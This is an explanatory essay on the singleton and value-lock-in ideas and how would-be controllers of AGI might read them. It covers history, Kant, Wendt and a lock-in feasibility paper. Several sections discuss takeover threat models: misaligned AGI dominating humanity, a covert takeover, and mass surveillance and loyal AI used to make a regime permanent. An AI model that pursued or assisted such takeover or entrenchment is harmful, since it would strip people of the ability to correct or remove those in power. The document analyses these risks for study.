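# The singleton and value lock-in as attractions to those who want to control AGI

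## AGI, world control and the two ways of reading a warning

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do practically all intellectual work at least as well as people. For decades, writers have asked what would happen if one person, company or state ended up directing it, and two ideas recur in their answers. A singleton, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced around the turn of the century, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Value lock-in, a main concern of the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, is an event after which far fewer sets of values can still come to guide the long-term future. Both men worried about what might go wrong, though Bostrom also thought that the right kind of singleton could do a great deal of good. A would-be controller, meaning a person, company or state that wants to direct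 AGI and, through it, world affairs, may read the same work as describing a position worth holding.

### How control of AI could become control of the world

AGI alone would not give anyone control of the world. Scenarios in which someone gains that control usually involve superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes the standard scenario, in which an AI system improves itself, the improved version does the same, and the process continues with no apparent limit until the system has a decisive strategic advantage. This term, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), means a lead large enough to dominate every rival. If nobody gains such a lead, the world stays multipolar, with several independent powers at the top level. A treaty could keep it that way,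 and states might sign one because they fear self-improving machines or a singleton.

Whether a lead in AI could ever be that large is disputed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race between states, ties the assumption specifically to superintelligence. With mere AGI, a country might gain more from spreading the technology through its economy than from inventing it first, and its rivals could probably keep rough military parity by doing the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a state that has its AGI under control still faces the risk of catastrophic misuse long after inventing it, and that a holder who wants to survive cannot use it however it likes.

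The phrase "under control" raises the issue of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, whether or not those goals are good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma that arises if an AGI can dominate humanity. If the AGI is misaligned, it may do so in pursuit of goals that no human chose. If it is aligned, it pursues human goals, and some particular humans then hold more concentrated power than anyone has held before. They could take over covertly, or use the AGI to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. If several people have access, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. Safety researchers want progress on alignment for everyone's sake, but a would-be controller needs it too, because he can't use an AGI that ignores its makers.

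All this was remote when Bostrom first wrote about it, but it is less so now. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" there. Mollick calls it jagged because it falls well short of people in parts of many tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, ranks it first of 74 models, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of it on the authors' own test of commercially valuable work, which also included models from Google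 and several Chinese developers. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A handful of companies, three of them American, now build the strongest public models, so they are the first to consider when asking who might one day direct an AGI.

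### Where the two ideas come from

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by 1998. In a mailing-list post that September, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, he described a power without external competition, bound only by physics and "by self-imposed standards". He also stated the thesis that a permanent singleton would form before very long.

The word "singleton" then appeared in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's 2002 survey of the ways humanity could die out or throw away its potential. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly, and those that spent resources on play or other unproductive pleasures would lose out to those that did not. A society could tax the more productive minds to protect the rest, but if it did so alone, it would fall behind its neighbours. Bostrom therefore concluded, without appealing to anyone's ambition, that the remedy might require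 a single independent agent at the top.

In a section of the same paper on a repressive totalitarian global regime, Bostrom imagines a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and "could select its goals". If the machine became powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers. Bostrom classes this as an existential risk, but his description is also a fairly exact account of what an owner or designer would have to do to bring it about.

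In 2005 Bostrom wrote up his informal remarks from 2002 as a short note, *What is a Singleton?*, which a journal published the following year. The note gave the singleton its usual definition and discussed its advantages and disadvantages (Bostrom, 2005). In 2014, *Superintelligence* presented the singleton and a multipolar world as alternative outcomes of the development of machine intelligence, depending on whether one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage.

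In 2022, MacAskill was concerned less with who rules than with which values last. He wrote in his book that advanced AI could let "those in power" lock in their values indefinitely, partly because software can copy itself exactly and need not age. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected that MacAskill had conflated a takeover by one power, which could then forbid deviation, with competition among many powers, which could weed out all but the fittest values. Hanson's distinction is useful here because only a takeover would let a would-be controller choose which values last.

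Later work has joined the two ideas. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a country or coalition that became much stronger than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government, and its constitution might last for an extremely long time because it would have no competitors left. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the events that are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive.

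### "Perpetually stable"

Near the end of his note, Bostrom writes that "once formed, a future singleton might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it prevent internal challenges. He neither praises nor condemns this stability in that sentence, and whether readers find it attractive or alarming depends on whether they expect to control the singleton or live under it.

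An ordinary citizen would live under the singleton and has no reason to think she would run it. To her, the sentence means that bad rule could never be undone. A few paragraphs earlier, Bostrom explains why that would be worse than any bad government so far. When a single state ruins its economy today, competitors may overtake it or neighbours may invade. Some of its people leave, inventions arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to better-run societies. Under a bad singleton, none of these protections would operate, and a whole civilisation would go bad at once.

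A would-be controller who reads the note learns that good rule could never be undone, and by good rule he means his own. He sees every protection on Bostrom's list as a threat. Governments fall because competitors overtake them, people emigrate, or a prosperous neighbour's example unsettles those at home. The holder of a permanent singleton would face none of these dangers.

The citizen and the would-be controller can agree on every fact and still read Bostrom's sentence differently. Permanence magnifies the good or harm a regime does, and the sentence leaves open whether the regime would be good or bad. The citizen does not know who will rule, so she has to consider every kind of ruler, including the kind whose mistakes people have always relied on time and rivals to correct. The would-be controller assumes that he will rule and that his rule will be good.

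His reading is weakest here. Rulers commonly believe they rule well, even those whom hardly anyone else would defend, so a ruler's belief is poor evidence that he does. The usual way to find out is to leave other people able to remove him if he turns out to be wrong, and permanent rule takes that ability away.

A "might" is also less useful to him than to the citizen. A modest chance of endless tyranny is reason enough for the citizen to take some trouble to avoid it, but a plan to take control has to work. The security technologies must arrive and perform as hoped, the AI must do what its holder wants, and he must gain control before any competitor does. Bostrom notes that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be costly and risky.

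Bostrom's note is even-handed about singletons, though, so a would-be controller who is drawn to the idea is not simply misreading a warning. The note's examples include a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship, and the benefits it lists include protection against a state, elite group or individual that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly. He does not say that any particular party should create one, but a reader inclined to seek control can find in the note a respectable reason for trying to create one first.

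### The hazard of pointing

Publishing a warning of this kind creates what Bostrom later called an attention hazard, the risk that drawing attention to an idea, even one already public, helps someone do harm with it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists it among the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom argues that repeating an idea can do harm even if it has already been published, because a person who wants to do harm has countless ways to go about it, most of them poor, and does not know which to pursue. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, they tell him that viruses deserve his time more than conventional explosives do. The better they identify their own worst vulnerability, the more useful their conclusions are to him. Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire, since a clumsy attempt suggests that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's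 example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A founder or head of government has many possible ambitions, and a literature explaining that control of the first superintelligence could permanently settle the future draws attention to one of them. Whether anyone has acquired the ambition this way is a separate and much harder question. Bostrom restricted his catalogue to true information, and nobody knows whether a singleton could last forever, so the claim that it could may not fit his definition. A ruler who wrongly believed the claim could do just as much damage before learning otherwise.

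### Telling the two uses apart

The same sentence about a singleton or lock-in can warn one reader and attract another, so the use of either term in a speech or strategy paper shows little about what its author wants. What the author proposes to do about the end state, whether one unchallengeable power or one fixed set of values, is better evidence. An author who wants to prevent that end state is using the ideas as a warning, while one who wants to reach it, or to keep a rival from reaching it, is using them as an attraction.

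Keeping dominance from a rival is sometimes a way of preventing anyone from having it, as with a treaty that bars every state, including its sponsors, from seeking it. But a programme to achieve dominance before an enemy does is still an attempt to achieve it, even if its backers sincerely fear the enemy. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". That forecast could support a treaty as well as a race. It becomes an attraction when used to argue that the United States must therefore be first.

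Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he hopes that they can turn their lead into "a durable advantage". This goal is well short of a singleton, because a coalition has several members and its weaker rivals would still exist.

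In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill writes that if lock-in will occur either way, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values over narrow ones, though removing the risk altogether would be better still. A would-be controller could adopt the fallback as written if he had persuaded himself that lock-in is inevitable and that his own values are the open-minded ones.

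According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), talk of extreme AI futures, whether salvation or apocalypse, helps to justify concentrating control over AGI in a few hands. If that is right, a warning can help someone seeking that control even when its author wants nobody to hold such power. It would still be a warning, and evidence of its effect would have to come from what other people did after hearing it.

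## What a singleton is

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton has a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. This agency also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton needs much more power to prevent threats than to control "major features". An agency that could defeat every rival but one would fail the first requirement. It could meet the second by collecting taxes and settling borders while leaving most of life alone. A singleton might therefore govern very little, even though nobody could remove it against its will.

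How much of the universe counts as the "world" depends on who can reach whom. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

### More than world government

A world government is the most familiar kind of singleton, and it could be a democratic republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom also imagines a friendly superintelligent machine, strong enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, which then dominates the world. A singleton could also form without anyone taking power, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would count the shared values, together with everyone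 who holds them, as the agency.

His most extreme example of a singleton is a self-enforcing moral code. Such a code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, a holdout does better by joining, so eventually everybody joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton with nobody in charge. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, similarly says that a singleton requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

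The term also does not specify what life under a singleton would be like. Bostrom thinks some singletons could resemble a liberal democracy, where an enormous variety of people and groups pursue their own ends. A machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and its subjects would hardly notice it. At the other extreme, Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and might destroy the existing one on coming to power.

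Bostrom applies the word "singleton" to such different things because they can all solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but everyone ends up worse off. He thinks intelligent species that can solve these problems may develop very differently in the long run from species that can't.

### Hegemons, monopolists and front-runners

Several kinds of dominance resemble a singleton but fall short of one. A hegemon is the strongest state in a system of states. It wins most disputes, but the other states still tax their own people and command their own armies, and they may unite against it. A monopoly controls the market for one product, but governments can still tax it, regulate it or break it up.

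A technological lead, even a very large one, is only a means of creating a singleton. Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter to its security. Until it does so, the world is still multipolar, and if it never does, its lead may run out. An agency with a decisive strategic advantage may therefore not form a singleton, either because it chooses not to or because it tries and fails.

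### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had such an opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, it could have used this monopoly to create a singleton. But the monopoly alone did not make the United States a singleton, because the country lacked both necessary powers. It did not stop the crash programme to build a bomb that Stalin launched in August 1945, and the Soviet Union had one four years later. It also could not tax the Soviet Union, move its borders or even get it to sign a plan for atomic energy.

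Bernard Baruch drew up that plan and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He proposed international control of atomic energy, with set penalties for violations such as illegally owning a bomb. He also wanted to stop members from using their veto to escape those penalties, but the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. At the end of the year, ten commission members voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to block it, as Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The US Department of Energy's history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

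If Stalin had accepted, the new authority would have been closer to a singleton than the United States ever was, since no great power could have vetoed its punishments. But it would have governed only one technology. Andrei Gromyko, the diplomat who had answered Baruch for the Soviet side, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

In October 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation, the embryo of a world government, and press the Soviet Union to join, if necessary by threatening war. If the Soviets had time to consider and still refused, he thought a war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He expected either their consent or their defeat to "render the Confederation invincible". NZPA's *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War* reported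 that in a London speech two years later he dismissed a ban on making atomic weapons as "futile" and called for a single world authority with a complete monopoly.

Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's position. Perkins (1994) describes it as conditional advocacy of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, replies that Russell advocated only a threat, which he meant to prevent war, and contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once. On either reading, Russell wanted to turn a temporary lead into a lasting world authority before the lead ran out. Einstein proposed a friendlier alternative, which was to invite the Soviets and go ahead without them if they declined. That would have avoided the threat, but if the Soviets had declined, a great power would have remained outside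 the authority and there would have been no singleton.

Russell's plan depended on the Soviet Union giving in to the threat. Blitz notes that Russell never publicly addressed the analysis of George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union. Kennan warned that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down, even when that was the sensible choice. If it had refused, Russell would have had to choose between a war and an empty threat. Anyone who hopes to turn a lead into supremacy by ultimatum has the same problem, unless the lead is so large that the other side's answer hardly matters.

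### A treaty and a laboratory

A strong arms-control treaty can solve a global coordination problem without creating a singleton, because the states that sign it keep their sovereignty and usually the option of leaving. Similarly, the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that collective security, in which every state promises to defend every other, would not amount to a world state because it would have no right to stop a member from seceding and rearming.

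Whether mutual restraints amount to a singleton is less clear when they become hard to escape. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Daniel Deudney (2016) wants to move the world out of anarchy through increasingly authoritative mutual restraints. One measure he has considered is a global agency that holds part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons. He regards such a system as a world government without a world state. Bostrom's definition might cover it if the restraints worked so well together that no state could break out, since the definition also covers a moral code, which needs no central institution. If states could still break out, the system would be an unusually good treaty rather than a singleton.

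People sometimes use "singleton" for a single AGI laboratory with no rivals. This is a mistake, because such a laboratory would have a monopoly in one industry and might have no power over the world order. Some government would have jurisdiction over its buildings and could arrest its directors. The laboratory might create a singleton if its AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, but so might a government that seized the laboratory, or the AI itself if its makers lost control. Someone who argues that a single careful laboratory would be safer than a race is not necessarily arguing for a singleton, though he may be arguing for a step towards one.

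### Bostrom's case for and against

Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a good singleton could solve and a world of independent powers might not. It could end arms races, which are costly even when they do not lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonise space, in which, according to a model by Robin Hanson, competing colonists would burn up resources they might have shared. It could prevent extreme inequality if it were in place before any group gained a decisive technological lead. And it could steer evolution away from the outcomes that worried Bostrom in 2002 by changing which traits help people or machines survive and multiply.

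The privileged group that Bostrom wants to forestall might itself form a singleton, a problem for his argument about inequality that he partly acknowledges. His remedy is to form a fairer singleton first, and its advantage depends entirely on who forms it and how they behave. The arms-race argument is less vulnerable to this problem, but a good treaty might secure much of the same benefit at lower risk.

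Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, there are no outside competitors or models to limit the damage, as there are when a single state goes bad. He adds that some singletons would waste a lot on extra layers of bureaucracy, and that in some situations trying to prevent a singleton or to create one by force could be dangerous. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to preserve some of the protection that separate states provide.

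### "Soulless despotism" and decay

Critics of world government raised the objection about eggs and baskets long before Bostrom did. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to their merger under one dominant power. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that "a soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) finds in this argument both the fear that a world government would be all-powerful and the fear that it would be powerless.

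Wendt answers Kant's worry about distance by pointing out that a government can now project force across the whole planet, which was impossible in Kant's day. But technology that lets a distant government enforce its laws also lets a tyrannical one survive. This is a stronger reason to fear despotism than Kant had, since he could expect a universal tyranny to fall apart.

Scholars dispute whether Kant objected to a world state as such. Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, reads him as objecting to one established by coercion. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that most states began in violence and Kant still expected them to reform. On Fang's reading, reform depends on conditions that a world state lacks. A ruler with foreign rivals has to leave his subjects enough freedom for trade and industry to flourish, and with that freedom they also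 educate themselves and start to argue about politics. A ruler without rivals has no such incentive, and the affairs of a world state would be too remote to hold most people's interest. Someone who wanted to control AGI and rule through it would probably use coercion, so Kant's objection would apply on either reading. On Fang's, the danger would remain even if every state had joined freely.

Hanson's objection is more about decay than cruelty. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that some systems keep improving while others grow rigid and die. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to improve. Large software systems, legal codes, individual firms and empires tend to rot. The mechanism is fairly clear in software, where each change makes the parts depend more on one another and so makes the next change harder, until eventually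 the owners throw the system away and write a new one. Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to but leaves the question open.

If a singleton decays as software and empires do, nobody outside it could build a replacement. Bostrom's suggestion that it could contain a variety of societies is a partial answer. Competition among provinces could keep farming, science and local law in good order, but not the agency at the top, which by definition can prevent anything from displacing it. A superintelligent machine might keep renewing itself, and Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy. Hanson's examples are all biological or human systems, so they are weak evidence about such a machine and better evidence about a person or party that hopes to rule through ordinary institutions.

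### Whether a singleton will form

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question and thinks it "more likely true than not". His evidence includes the long growth of political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography could hinder centralised singletons. A catastrophe might also build support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

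This hypothesis is weaker than it may sound because it has no deadline, and many things become likely over millions of years. Bostrom's 1998 thesis, by contrast, was that a permanent singleton would form before very long. The hypothesis would also be true if everyone's values slowly converged. Someone could therefore accept it and still know almost nothing about whether a founder or government could take control of the world this century.

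Wendt goes further and argues that a world state is inevitable, probably within about a hundred years of his writing. By a state he means an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, so its subjects must accept it as rightful, which Bostrom does not require of a singleton. In Wendt's theory, people and groups struggle to be recognised as equals, and under anarchy they can go to war for that recognition. As weapons improve, war becomes more destructive, and the system moves through five stages: states that see one another as enemies, states that respect one another's sovereignty, a society that settles disputes peacefully, collective security, and finally a world state. The first four stages are unstable because somebody can still withdraw recognition and resort to killing. Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities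 in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today, though he concedes that decolonisation reversed this trend for a time.

Wendt argues that if the Axis powers had won the Second World War and conquered the world, they would have had to recognise the conquered as full subjects or face revolts that broke up their empire. He similarly replies to Kant that a world despotism could exist but would not last. Bostrom's stable singleton contradicts this only if surveillance and mind control can suppress the demand for recognition indefinitely, and nobody knows whether they can.

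Few scholars have followed Wendt. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, part of an exchange with him (Shannon and Wendt, 2005), Vaughn Shannon disputed that a world state is inevitable. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry found practically no theorist in favour of a coercive, centralised world government. Wendt himself warned that people who believe a world state is inevitable could use that belief to justify forcing history along, even by war against those who disagree.

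Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons make anarchy too dangerous to keep, but he thinks they also block the usual way of ending it. States used to form when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbours, but countries can now destroy one another more easily than they can conquer one another. He fears one exception, a state that controlled the space around the Earth and could fire on the ground from there, which would make it a de facto world sovereign. This is one of the reasons he gives for abandoning large-scale expansion into space. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, thinks people can reduce the risk of totalitarian rule. Superintelligence might be another exception, because Deudney's argument holds only while no one can disarm a nuclear power without suffering retaliation.

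### The unnamed ruler

Bostrom's definition does not specify who rules, how they came to power or what they want. That makes it useful for comparing possible futures, but also lets a reader imagine himself, his company or his country at the top. A citizen who pictures a world republic and a founder who pictures his own laboratory in charge can both say they favour a singleton.

However, only two of Bostrom's six examples, the dictatorship and the transcending upload, put an individual in command. A world republic would be a singleton, but its president would not, because voters could replace her while the republic stayed supreme. The maker of the friendly machine would not be in command either, because Bostrom describes a machine whose plans nothing else, including its maker, can thwart. If he could still overrule it, he would be the agency at the top and the machine would be his tool.

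## What value lock-in is and how it could be made to last

Even a singleton leaves open which values will guide the future, because a ruler nobody can remove may still change his mind. Value lock-in largely settles which values those will be. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it in terms of an event before which powerful actors might come to adopt any of many different values. After the event, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the paper also counts one that ends after millions of years if it makes a large difference to how good the long-run future is.

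They considered a simpler definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, under which something is locked in when it is "almost impossible to change", but rejected it because it depends on who would be making the change. An AI built to dislike a certain reform might have the power to carry it out but never do so. Their own definition avoids this problem because it depends only on how likely the values are to change. They acknowledge the drawback that it treats a rash ruler who locks in his current opinions much like a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to.

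In his 2025 essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of. He thinks the central cases are those in which people with power shape society in a certain way and never choose to stop, though they could. The values that last may also include rules for their own revision, so a constitution that lets voters change the laws could be locked in while the laws themselves kept changing.

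### With and without a singleton

Value lock-in limits which values can still prevail. It can happen without a singleton, meaning a ruling power that no rival can displace, and a singleton can exist without locking in any values.

| | Values locked in | Values still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton** | A world government uses AI to enforce one constitution indefinitely | A democratic world republic changes its aims as its voters do |
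| **No singleton** | Several powers, none able to conquer another, each enforce a different fixed constitution | Today's independent states, whose values shift from one generation to the next |

MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a singleton if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way. For example, if nobody could conquer a settled star system, whoever claimed it first could keep it indefinitely, and the early claimants' values would spread across space in roughly their starting proportions. The claimants' constitutions would have to differ in their fundamental values, because powers that shared those values would count as a singleton.

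A dictator could also rule the world without locking anything in. MacAskill accepts that such a ruler might later give up power or think hard about his values, though he expects less reflection from a dictator who never has to hear an opposing view. Someone who wants his values to guide the whole world permanently therefore needs both supremacy and lock-in, but if he would be content to fix the values of his own country, he might not need supremacy, provided his neighbours could never overrun it.

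### Storing values without loss

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make it technically possible to store detailed values without loss, to run institutions that act on them faithfully, and to defend those institutions for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their argument requires AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, but not superintelligence.

Writing already preserves values for a long time, but incompletely. Nobody can determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they did not write down enough. Later generations could put such questions to a stored mind. This might be an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, or an AI that had spent a long time asking an institution's founders how they wanted their principles to apply in awkward cases.

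Digital storage makes such a mind very hard to corrupt by accident. If a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. The same method protects calculations, and the extra hardware needed per step grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation with a trillion steps therefore needs only about twice as much extra hardware per step as one with a million. Copies kept on different continents would protect against earthquakes and fires, and then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

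This is one of the most solid parts of the argument, since engineers already know how to do most of it. It assumes that errors occur independently in different pieces of hardware, which is reasonable for small faults. But it doesn't ensure that the stored mind has the right values in the first place.

### Keeping the institution faithful

An institution would need AI that tried to do what its founders wanted, so the argument assumes that somebody has solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough. The AI would only have to be about as capable as a person, with values close to those of its makers. A dominant institution could also ban less carefully built competitors, so the makers could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying the inside of each system in great detail. If nobody can align real systems, Finnveden and colleagues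 expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

Even a well-aligned AI must keep learning to run anything, and learning might change its values. If its values were stored separately from its beliefs, learning new facts would not change them. But people's values and beliefs are intertwined, and an AGI's may be too. One proposal is to keep an original copy of the system and start it afresh to judge each hard case, before its values have had time to drift. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

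Even if James Madison could be consulted today, he would need a briefing on the last two centuries, and whoever wrote it could sway his verdict. The proposed remedy is to run many copies of the mind being consulted, describe the case to them in different ways, let them argue, and take a majority vote.

If five copies each judge a case wrongly 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. With eleven copies, the figure falls to about 0.03%. But there may also be a 1% chance of a fault that every copy shares, perhaps a flaw in the original mind or a false statement in all the briefings. Five copies are then wrong about 1.8% of the time and eleven about 1.03%, and no number of copies can bring the figure below 1%. If each hard case carried a separate 1% risk of a shared fault, an institution that decided a hundred of them would have about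 a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Copies of a single mind are especially likely to share faults, which voting among them is poorly suited to correct. Finnveden and his co-authors recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random. For shared faults, they suggest having copies that have not seen the troubling information question those that have, and inspecting the systems' internal workings for signs of doubt about the institution's principles. If a question still caused problems, the institution could refuse to consider it and accept a poor but harmless answer. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy and even technological progress.

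Given all these options, the authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about the case of a million years on Earth, since it would be compatible with complete stagnation.

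### Defending it

An institution with faithful machines could still be overthrown by somebody else, so the authors assume here that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else, do all its essential work without human help, and watch anyone who might be dangerous. It would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

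Watching everyone would be expensive but perhaps affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, a full-time artificial watcher for one person would have cost nearly $88,000 a year, had the software existed. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same watcher might cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. The authors doubt that a secure regime would need to watch everyone this closely. They worry mainly about hacking, because one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

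Natural disasters would threaten machines less than they threaten people. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption endangers humanity mostly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power through a few dark years. Aliens might eventually be stronger, but the authors think a meeting is probably billions of years away.

This reasoning shows how a dominant institution could stay dominant, but not how it would become dominant. It assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and arm it. A founder with one company, or a president with one country, has nowhere near that much support. Finnveden and his co-authors also say they are mostly arguing about whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is. They think it possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could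 not later change.

### What used to end tyrannies

Past rulers have also wanted permanence, and none has achieved it. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether the totalitarian states of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature by terror, and he notes that ordinary dictatorships have often lasted much longer.

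Hitler fell because he lost a war, and Caplan sees no sign that Germans would otherwise have removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the system: Khrushchev killed far fewer people and freed most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese farm for themselves and resume fairly normal lives. Caplan argues that these leaders made the changes because they no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth, not because failure forced them to. Communist rule had been very secure while millions starved, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

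If Caplan is right that death was the main obstacle, technology might remove it. AI does not age, and faster medical progress might keep a human ruler alive indefinitely. However, Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. Both claims can be true, because most dictators lose power for other reasons long before old age, while Stalin and Mao had already dealt with the other threats to their rule.

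The threat to a regime that AGI would change most is disloyalty among generals and officials. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside. Caplan thought better surveillance would not save a totalitarian regime, because the real threat comes from secret sceptics within the ruling party, who look loyal until one of them reaches the top. He wondered whether brain scans or genetic screening might find them. AGI would offer a simpler solution by removing the need for human officials. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. This would probably be a poor plan, because copies of a human mind might fight one another, as Finnveden et al. point out, since each would care about its own happiness. A newly designed AI with no interest in its own advancement would serve Stalin better.

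MacAskill goes further and suggests that a future dictator might not need terror if he could design the beings he ruled to approve of him. Such a state would hardly be totalitarian by Caplan's definition.

New technology has also upset old orders by helping new ideas spread. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. It lasted twenty years and killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The Church had eliminated one rival set of values, but it could not keep others from arising, and Protestantism later spread with the help of the printing press. A ruler who wanted to lock in his values today would also have to prevent new inventions from helping rival values spread. Finnveden and his co-authors think the threat from new technology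 would end once society had invented everything important, or earlier if the ruler was already so strong that no invention could let a powerless group overtake him.

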